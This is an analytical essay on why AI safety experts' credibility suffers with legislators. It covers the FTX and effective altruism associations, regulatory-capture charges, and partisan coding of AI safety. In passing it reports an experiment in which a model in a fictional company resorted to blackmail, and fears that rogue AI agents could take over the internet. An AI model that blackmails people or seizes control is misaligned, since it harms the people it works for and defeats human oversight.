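Suspecting other effective altruists because Bankman-Fried was both an effective altruist and a criminal is guilt by association, and it is a poor inference. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, puts the movement at tens of thousands of people, and a handful of criminals among them reveals almost nothing about the honesty of the rest. But guilt by association takes very little reasoning, and people often make poor inferences, so it is worth checking whether they made this one.

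AI safety experts mostly didn't lose credibility with the American public over FTX's collapse, because most Americans had never heard of effective altruism (EA). In early 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities found 233 people who had. Only 13 of them mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it, according to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* estimates that only 1% to 3% of Americans really knew the term, with no dramatic rise between May 2022 and October 2023. YouGov found that attitudes toward EA were still overwhelmingly positive after the collapse.

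These results are reassuring about voters but much less so about policymakers. Congressional aides are more likely than the average American to know what EA is, and no published poll has asked them about it. The questions also measured whether people thought of FTX unprompted, but a lobbyist who wants to discredit a witness can bring it up. Rethink Priorities is part of the EA community, though that seems a minor concern by comparison.

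There is better reason to doubt the movement's judgement. Several of Bankman-Fried's colleagues quit Alameda in 2018 over his conduct, and Time magazine reported in 2023 that some of them had warned EA leaders about him. The leaders continued to praise him. It is embarrassing that people who specialise in foreseeing unlikely disasters missed one involving a friend. Professional investors with far more access to FTX's accounts missed it too, so the failure was not unique to EA. Misjudging a person and a conflict of interest also has little bearing on whether someone can tell that an AI model is deceiving its testers.

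Effective altruists seem to have taken the episode harder than the public did. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reports that their average satisfaction with their community was 6.99 out of 10 just after the collapse and 6.77 a year later. The drop is small, and satisfaction is only a rough measure of trust in the leaders' judgement, but it shows that satisfaction did not recover once the headlines stopped.

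The most serious doubt is about reasoning that puts ends above rules. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who cares only about expected value never stops. After ten rounds the expected value is up by 22%, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at his trial that he thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit into his utilitarian ethics.

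A legislator could reasonably wonder whether someone who believes that humanity's survival is at stake would distort the truth to protect it. EA's leaders reply that they had told people for years not to do harm in pursuit of good consequences, and MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, contains that warning. It is also unclear how much philosophy had to do with the fraud. Days after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried agreed with a Vox reporter that his talk about ethics had been largely a front, and if so, he stole for ordinary reasons. None of the polls asked whether people think effective altruists would lie for a good cause, so we don't know how common this suspicion is.

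### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. Within five days Altman had his job back, and Toner and McCauley had agreed to leave the board.

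There is little evidence for the claim, made by the investor Vinod Khosla and accepted by many people in Silicon Valley, that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism was to blame. The other two directors, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, had no comparable ties to the movement. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

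By then, people had settled on EA as the most obvious explanation, because the directors had refused to give details during the week when everyone was paying attention. This damage was largely avoidable. The FTX fraud contributed to it only by making the movement's name familiar to reporters and investors.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training language models on human feedback, which made ChatGPT possible, and he founded the Alignment Research Center. He has put the chance of an AI takeover that kills most people at 10% to 20%. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at NIST, the federal standards agency, objected to his expected appointment at the new US AI Safety Institute, and that some had threatened to resign. They feared his links to EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

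The report relied on anonymous sources, and no wave of resignations became public. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the appointment on 16 April, 19 days after a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. Her decision is stronger evidence than the anonymous complaints, and it suggests that the fraud had not made effective altruists unacceptable hires in Washington.

The complaints still deserve some attention. NIST's scientists specialize in measurement, and they may have found a man known for estimating the probability of a world-ending catastrophe an odd colleague, whatever movement he belonged to.

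### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The Trump administration used the label against Anthropic in a contract dispute. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for killing without human control or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In the statement, which Peacock reproduces in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026), he accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He also called its terms of service "defective altruism", Common Dreams reported.

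A second round of criticism began in mid-September. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to pace the development of AI, chip stocks fell, and President Trump turned on the "doomers". The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the caption "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026).

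The following week, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes the memo's claims that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". "Shrimp" refers to the movement's work on animal welfare. The memo mentions Bankman-Fried but does not connect him to the rest of its case.

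That omission suggests that FTX is not the main source of hostility. If it were, the attacks should have been fiercest in 2022 and 2023, when the scandal was fresh. Instead, officials attacked when Anthropic refused a contract term, and again when its chief executive upset the stock market. The memo's complaints about shrimp, foreigners and "machine minds" do not depend on FTX. EA is also a convenient target because its members are young, highly educated and mostly left-leaning, and Forlini points out that opponents can easily caricature them as an elite sect.

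FTX matters more to critics on the left. Torres, a former insider, says the most obvious thing to mention about EA is that it "produced" Bankman-Fried, and Futrelle calls him its "fraud-addled poster boy". Effective altruists have also helped to keep attention on FTX. Manifund, the funding platform, recently hired Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud, despite what Jacobin describes as considerable uproar.

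The effective altruism label can also be used to discount testimony. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel at first took the story at face value. After looking into Coxon's past, he described him in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) as a "long-time AGI doomer" whose EA network had helped him stage the announcement. This criticism is partly fair, because a resignation is stronger evidence when the work itself changed the person's mind, so it matters if Coxon held these fears before he was hired. But his earlier views have no bearing on anything he saw at the company, which other people can confirm or deny.

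### Too close to the companies

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the magazine AI Frontiers published an attack on effective altruism from the opposite direction. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to restrain them, and too relaxed about letting machines inherit the future. He wants "humanists" to lead instead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the related charge in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy machines.

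Effective altruism has real ties to Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the risks of advanced AI, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its models. A year later, the company's share listing made many of his new colleagues rich. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) expects a new group of millionaires and billionaires who are effective altruists or close to it. People who own part of a company can find reasons why it should keep going without being corrupt.

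The EA reply predates Williams's article. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that someone can believe AI may well destroy humanity and still do good by working on safety at a company building it. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, defends Anthropic's conduct towards the Pentagon against charges of hypocrisy and naivety. Anthropic gave up government business rather than drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous killing, which is some evidence that it will lose money to keep its principles. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop building more powerful models, since that would cost it far more.

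Many safety researchers have already given up on Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Trump's advisers accuse effective altruists of trying to stop AI, while Williams accuses them of being unable to. Each accusation is true of some effective altruists, so an aide who learns that a witness is one still doesn't know what the witness wants Congress to do.

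## The charge that safety warnings serve large AI companies

Williams thinks effective altruists are too close to AI companies to restrain them. Many other critics suspect that the warnings themselves benefit the companies. A senator who believes this has a reason to ignore even an honest and well-informed safety expert, since acting on the advice might strengthen the firms that most need watching.

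### Hype, distraction and capture

The charge comes in three versions, each of which needs different evidence. The hype version holds that warnings advertise the product, because they imply that software powerful enough to wipe out humanity can also do useful work for a business, such as accounting. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, suggested in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic might be "a marketing stunt" of this kind.

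One version of the charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave worker exploitation and data theft as examples, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Greenwood (2026) makes the point through satire in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagining a country that neglects the engineers who study drone collisions with passenger jets. It instead pays new graduates to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people.

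The charge of regulatory capture is that safety warnings frighten governments into passing rules that only large firms can afford. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made this charge in October 2023. He told reporters, according to Business Insider, that some large companies would rather not compete with open source models, which anyone can download and alter, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Ng objected mainly to licences for AI, and SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that he supported "thoughtful regulation". The same week, in a post that Futurism quoted, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by name of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

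On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's White House AI adviser, made the same charge, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state rules that hurt start-ups. In August 2026, after leaving the post, Sacks repeated the charge. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval.

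The left makes the same accusation. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as setting up their own standards body and called this "cartelization". They also suggested that the companies wanted a slowdown because they were burning through money. But while Sacks wants fewer new rules, Wimbish and Dayen want officials to use existing laws against the companies.

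### Stigler's theory, and Yandle's bootleggers

Regulatory capture means regulation that serves the firms it governs. Economists usually trace the idea to George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. An industry can seek cash subsidies, limits on new rivals, curbs on substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer limits on rivals to cash, because newcomers would enter to share a subsidy. When he wrote, for instance, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. *Against AI regulatory capture*, a 2026 conservative column in The Alpena News, uses the same board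 as a warning about AI.

Companies can get away with this because they are few and each has a lot at stake. Consumers are numerous, and each loses too little to organise, as an essay on Stigler's influence explains (ProMarket, 2021).

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so they threatened railways most in states where the average rail haul was short. Those states did set stricter limits, even after he allowed for the quality of their roads and the number of trucks on farms.

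His claim that industry benefits "as a rule" is too strong, and ProMarket also published a critique that lists it first among his weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, another economist in the same tradition, offers a more careful version, which Conversable Economist (2022) summarises: a rule can protect the public and still favour big firms. Proving that a drug is safe costs a small company relatively more than a large one, and the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis drove many small banks out of business.

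Stigler's theory doesn't explain why the public would support rules that benefit an industry. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, offered an answer in 1983. As a government economist, he had expected companies to welcome his attacks on costly rules, but some feared he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this using the example of laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws out of conviction, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained a day each week without legal competition. The bootleggers profited from the Baptists' respectable argument, and neither group had to lie or even meet the other.

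The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" argument to AI in June 2023. He cast safety campaigners as the Baptists, whom he called "naive ideologues", and said that the bootleggers often get what they want from such movements, according to SiliconANGLE. A month later he said that "big companies" wanted a "government-protected cartel". Confino (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* that his firm would not say which companies he meant, and notes that he sat on Meta's board.

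The theory fits opponents of regulation just as well. Sincere libertarians argue against rules, and investors and companies that don't want rules profit from the argument. In California, online advertisements against AI bills urged legislators to "stand with Little Tech", according to reporting quoted in Zvi's *AI #138 Part 2*. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups that represent much bigger companies, each reported nearly $200,000 of lobbying there. Finding a bootlegger on one side of an argument therefore does not show which side is right.

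### What a rule costs a small firm

The capture charge depends on the size of compliance costs relative to a firm's revenue. If a law costs every AI developer $5 million a year in lawyers, testing and paperwork, that takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's. But a law can exempt firms below a certain size. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

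| Annual revenue | Burden if every firm must comply | Burden with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0 |
| $100 million | 5% | 0 |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $65 billion | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Without a threshold, the $10 million firm spends half its revenue on compliance, a share 1,000 times as large as the $10 billion firm's, and probably closes. With the threshold, no firm spends more than about 1%, and the start-up has a small advantage over its larger rivals until it grows past the threshold. A law like this can't work the way Sacks describes, at least through compliance costs.

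Industry could have had a hand in the law despite the exemption. Stigler expected small firms to do better in politics than in the market. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8%. A threshold that exempts small firms can be a political concession to them in a law that large firms still find convenient.

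Some other burdens fall on small firms even when a revenue threshold exempts them. If a law stopped a large developer from releasing its models for free download, exempt start-ups that build on those models would suffer too. This harm worries Ng and Andreessen most. Waiting months for a licence would also hurt a firm with one product more than a firm with twenty. But some costs grow with the size of the model. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that safety rules would add at most 1% to 2% to the cost of training. Such a cost rises with a firm's spending, so it gives large firms little advantage.

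### Who worries, and since when

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls all three versions of the charge "clearly false". Alexander argues that the fear of extinction is not rare among people with no stake in AI companies, and that it appeared before the companies had anything to sell. The opposite would be expected if the companies had invented the fear to make money.

He begins with people outside the large AI companies. In a 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Bengio is a university scientist, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could warn people. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried.

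The timing of the warnings is also evidence against a plot. A transcript from October 2013 shows Amodei debating how to prevent an AI catastrophe, two years before OpenAI existed and more than seven before Anthropic did. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety. The same year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that AI companies form a coalition to avoid such a race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. At that point, at least, concern about safety was getting in the way of business. Sam Altman also wrote about the danger of superhuman machines in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI.

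This evidence is good enough to reject the idea that executives are faking their concern. Some harsh critics agree. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) says the warnings are not just marketing and that the people giving them mean what they say.

Warnings are also an unusual way to sell software. The Daily Wire itself compared them to Taco Bell promoting a burrito by describing what it will do to your intestines. Altman postponed OpenAI's share listing in September 2026, citing "everything happening with safety". The investor Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei had turned the public against AI and made it harder to build data centres. Still, Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year by then, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. The warnings clearly didn't scare customers away, but they probably didn't attract many either, since a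 business can try the product and see whether it works.

A better complaint about hype concerns how researchers present their results. Anthropic published an experiment in which its model, placed in a fictional company, resorted to blackmail. A member of its alignment team later said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The intended audience was policymakers, not customers. A dramatic experiment can still be sound, but an aide who was alarmed by it may feel manipulated on learning that its designers intended that reaction.

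The distraction charge is harder to test. It doesn't require anyone to be insincere, and it could be true even if the danger is real. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) argues that science-fiction scenarios are mainly "a vessel for fear" and do not lead to realistic policy. Butterick is a lawyer who sues AI companies over copyright, and he counts 142 such cases in the United States, so years of talk about extinction have not stopped people from suing over copyright. If that talk does crowd out other issues, it is more likely to do so in Congress, which passes few laws in a year, than in the courts, which can hear many cases at once.

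### What companies asked for, and whom the rules bind

If safety rules protected large companies, those companies should lobby for them, and in public many did at first. Altman and other executives asked Congress for regulation in May 2023. At a Senate forum that September, every technology executive present raised a hand when Chuck Schumer asked whether government needed to regulate AI. Within a week, Fortune (2023) reported industry leaders' warnings that regulation would stifle innovation. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI, had complained days earlier that the technology industry had held up regulation for years. He said officials were now "running around like headless chickens" (Taylor 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*).

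Their later conduct mostly fits Russell's account. OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, the most prominent attempt to write safety duties into law. Andreessen's firm and Brockman later funded Leading the Future's campaign against strict rules. This opposition seriously weakens the claim that the whole industry wants safety regulation as a barrier to competitors. Companies may want only regulation they can write themselves, but in that case the independent experts who support tougher laws are working against the companies' interests.

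Anthropic is the company that best fits the charge, because it supports binding rules and pays for campaigns in favour of them. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". He says many of the rules it had backed exempted firms with low revenue or low training costs, or covered only the most advanced models. Readers can check this in the bills, and he is right about laws like New York's.

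Kahn adds that rules can favour big firms a little and still be worth having. Restaurant chains find food safety law easier to follow than a family café does, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison makes Amodei's case look a bit stronger than it is, because opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars of computing power, and losing one competitor does more harm in a market that has only a handful.

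The capture charge is more convincing against measures unlike RAISE, because they create problems that a revenue threshold does not solve. A licensing agency decides who may enter the market, the power Stigler thought industries wanted most. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* objects to outside audits because nearly everyone qualified to run them works for the companies or for organisations they fund. The Prospect's complaint about cartels also has some force, since Amodei's proposal to slow AI down would let the largest firms coordinate. Competitors who agree to hold back a product normally break antitrust law, and their reasons for agreeing may include saving money.

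### Where Alexander's case is weak

Amodei's statements from 2013 show that he did not make up his fear to sell a product, but they are much weaker evidence about why Anthropic supports a particular bill in 2026. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) accept that the founders of both companies began with real fears about corporate AI, but argue that market incentives then turned the companies into the kind of corporation their founders had feared.

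A sincere warning can also serve the speaker's interest. In Yandle's terms, the same person at an AI company may be both the Baptist and the bootlegger. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone, and that his own company is the most careful, will sincerely conclude that his company should stay ahead and that the law should restrain the others. Vitalik Buterin (2026), who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this objection to Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Alexander wants to leave room for a plan in which careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safer. Buterin replies that this plan differs from an openly nationalistic race only in its more thoughtful tone.

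Some of Alexander's independent witnesses are less independent than others. The Daily Wire repeated a researcher's finding that groups which quickly promoted Coxon's announcement had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. One was the AI Futures Project, which has received more than $2.5 million since 2024. Its head is Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Alexander cites as someone who left the industry to warn about it. The Daily Wire takes the grants as evidence of coordination by people with a stake in Anthropic. A simpler explanation is that Tallinn has worried about AI for many years and gives money to people who share the worry. The grants also have no bearing on the academics in the survey, who are Alexander's better evidence.

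*The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI more concentrated and less transparent. If so, legislators should be careful about what they pass even if everyone who testified had good motives.

### Giving something up

People who lose money by speaking out can answer part of the charge. Economists call an act a costly signal if it requires a sacrifice that an insincere person would be unlikely to make.

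Suppose an aide thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker believes AI is extremely dangerous. Suppose also that 80% of executives who believe this would warn the public, and that 60% of those who don't would warn the public anyway, for publicity or favourable rules. Hearing the warning multiplies the odds of sincerity by 80/60, raising the aide's confidence only from 50% to 57%. Now suppose that 10% of believers would risk $2 million to speak, but only 0.5% of non-believers would. Hearing the warning from someone who took that risk multiplies the odds by 20, raising the aide's confidence from 50% to 95%. These percentages are made up, but the reasoning holds whenever the sacrifice deters pretenders much more than believers.

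Kokotajlo is the clearest example. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later dropped the threat, but his refusal still counts as evidence because he had already accepted the risk. Policymakers have good reason to trust his sincerity more than that of a serving executive whose wealth grows with the company.

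A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if it is real and other people can check it. Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions, but The Daily Wire objects that nobody knows what shares he still holds in OpenAI. Resigning can also bring fame and a new career in advocacy, which offset some of the loss. A company could signal its sincerity by supporting a law that hurts it, but paying $5 million out of $65 billion in revenue hardly hurts. Anthropic's support for modest rules is therefore weak evidence of its sincerity, and its refusal to give in to the Pentagon is better evidence.

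A sacrifice such as resigning shows that people believe what they say, not that they are right. Karpf mainly argues that outsiders needn't believe AI researchers just because the researchers are sincere. Those who resign are also likely to be the most worried people at their companies. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, far above most experts' estimates. A legislator who listened only to people who had quit would hear from an honest but unusually pessimistic group.

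### Experts with no company ties

The charge can also be made against academics who have never worked for an AI company, because it concerns who benefits from a warning as well as who gives it. DailyAI shows that in the post in which LeCun accused three chief executives of lobbying, he also told other scientists that they, along with Hinton and Bengio, were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. He did not say that Hinton or Bengio stood to gain. They were Baptists in Yandle's sense, and such people provide better cover when they are obviously independent.

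This makes the damage hard to repair. Even if an expert discloses every grant and turns down every consulting fee, a critic can still say that OpenAI will profit from her advice. She also often knows the AI companies' executives and uses many of the same phrases they do. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* remarks that effective altruists and their intellectual allies are everywhere among both the people building AI and those sounding the alarm. A busy aide may not try to tell the two groups apart.

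Some of the people who spread this charge have interests of their own. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the claim that AI safety is a "psyop" for big technology companies, and that this claim has influenced politicians and the White House. Johnston runs a watchdog group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, so he is not a neutral observer either. If he is right, some people in the AI industry are encouraging officials to distrust independent experts by claiming that those experts serve large AI companies.

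## How AI safety became tied to party politics

People in either party can be suspicious of who profits from a warning. Partisan coding, in which people come to see a claim as belonging to one political party or camp, gives roughly half of a legislature a reason to reject the claim, no matter who makes it or who pays them.

### Leaders, followers and experts

Most people, including most legislators, don't have time to work out for themselves whether advanced AI is dangerous, so they look at what politicians they already trust are saying. Joe Allen, an AI critic who works on Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, told Woolf that people look to politicians "for social proof, for signaling" (*How MAGA learned to love AI safety*).

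An issue starts to become partisan when prominent leaders take opposite positions on it. Their supporters tend to follow, especially if they had no firm opinion before. After that, anything an expert says about the issue helps one party and embarrasses the other, so listeners begin to judge her by the side she seems to help, even if she is repeating testimony that nobody found partisan three years earlier.

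Legislators have another reason to follow their party's position on AI safety, because their party's primary voters have also taken sides. A Republican who privately believes a safety expert might still vote against her advice for fear of a primary challenge.

*Endorsements vs. information* reports an October 2020 experiment in which endorsements from a politician and an expert had opposite effects on Americans' plans to get a Covid vaccine. In the control group, about two-thirds intended to get one once it was available. Telling people that Donald Trump endorsed vaccination cut that figure by about 9 points and widened the gap between the parties. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, raised it by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between parties. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's cancelled out the drop caused by Trump's.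 At that point an expert could still persuade people in both parties, though many Republicans later came to see Fauci as an opponent.

### *Nature* endorses Joe Biden

The best evidence of what happens to experts who openly take a side comes from the scientific journal *Nature*, which endorsed Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 4,260 American adults recruited in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic, and the other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design. Zhang then asked everyone how much they trusted the journal, and analysed the responses of the 3,885 people who had leaned towards Trump or Biden beforehand.

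The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations.

| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

A drop of 0.85 is very large for a short message, enough to move a typical respondent from the middle of the group to roughly the bottom fifth. Among Biden supporters, only the 0.11 gain was statistically significant.

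Trump supporters also acted on their distrust. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Of the Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 37.1% asked for *Nature*'s article. Reading about the endorsement lowered that share by 14.2 percentage points. The endorsement reduced readers' trust in the journal but barely changed anyone's view of Biden or Trump.

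The loss was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure *Nature* had made one. This suggests that people were learning something about the journal, and that organisations with a reputation for neutrality have the most to lose. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reran the analysis and confirmed the damage to *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that it spread to scientists in general.

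AI safety experts mostly support bills, though, while *Nature* endorsed a candidate, and the difference seems to matter. Zhang cites an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. An expert can therefore probably testify for a bill without losing much credibility, but joining a campaign to elect its sponsor seems riskier. Zhang's participants were members of the public, however, and legislators may be more used to experts with political opinions.

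Experts can also become associated with a party without endorsing anyone, if that party adopts their proposals and the other deliberately repeals them.

### From Biden's order to Krishnan's accusation

President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety Institute, which hired Paul Christiano. Congress passed nothing comparable, so federal safety policy depended on one Democratic president's order. It is hard to see what the experts should have done differently, since anyone who advises the government has to work with the administration in office.

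The order also covered discrimination and civil rights, subjects Republicans already distrusted in AI policy. The party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. This drew people who worried about AI escaping human control into an older quarrel about race, gender and free speech.

Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News notes that Trump did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, more than 16 months after the repeal.

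In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, argued that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally allied themselves with the left and were now angry at losing influence and credibility, as paraphrased in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). He also accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

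There is some truth in the view that AI safety is tied to the Democrats. Sam Bankman-Fried's publicly disclosed donations went almost entirely to Democrats, and the Biden administration took up the safety community's ideas. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". When David Sacks attacked Anthropic, one of its most prominent defenders was Reid Hoffman, an investor in the company. Sacks promptly called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Hoffman's support probably made Anthropic look more partisan. Amodei tried to repair relations with the administration by saying he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance's comments on AI.

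Describing AI safety experts as allied with the left overstates the connection. Many people on the left had dismissed warnings about human extinction from AI as a distraction from present harms, and safety experts had been briefing aides of both parties since at least 2023. Elon Musk, who spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024, had been warning about AI for a decade.

Krishnan's accusation also tended to reinforce itself. With no federal law in prospect, safety advocates put more effort into the states. California, which Democrats run, was the obvious choice because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Each success in Sacramento looked to Republicans like further proof that safety was a Democratic cause.

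### Two weeks in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post that accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post had 104 million views by the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes the public agreement from important staff who still worked there as new.

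The argument over AI safety had not yet split along party lines. Senators from both parties were proposing forms of oversight, and legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session.

At 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that in six to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet. His rivals agreed surprisingly quickly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman added his support at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction "correct" at 7 p.m.

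Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, set out what the plan contained:

- Outside evaluators would get offices, badges and laptops inside the companies, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.
- Frontier developers would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from the US government and other democracies.
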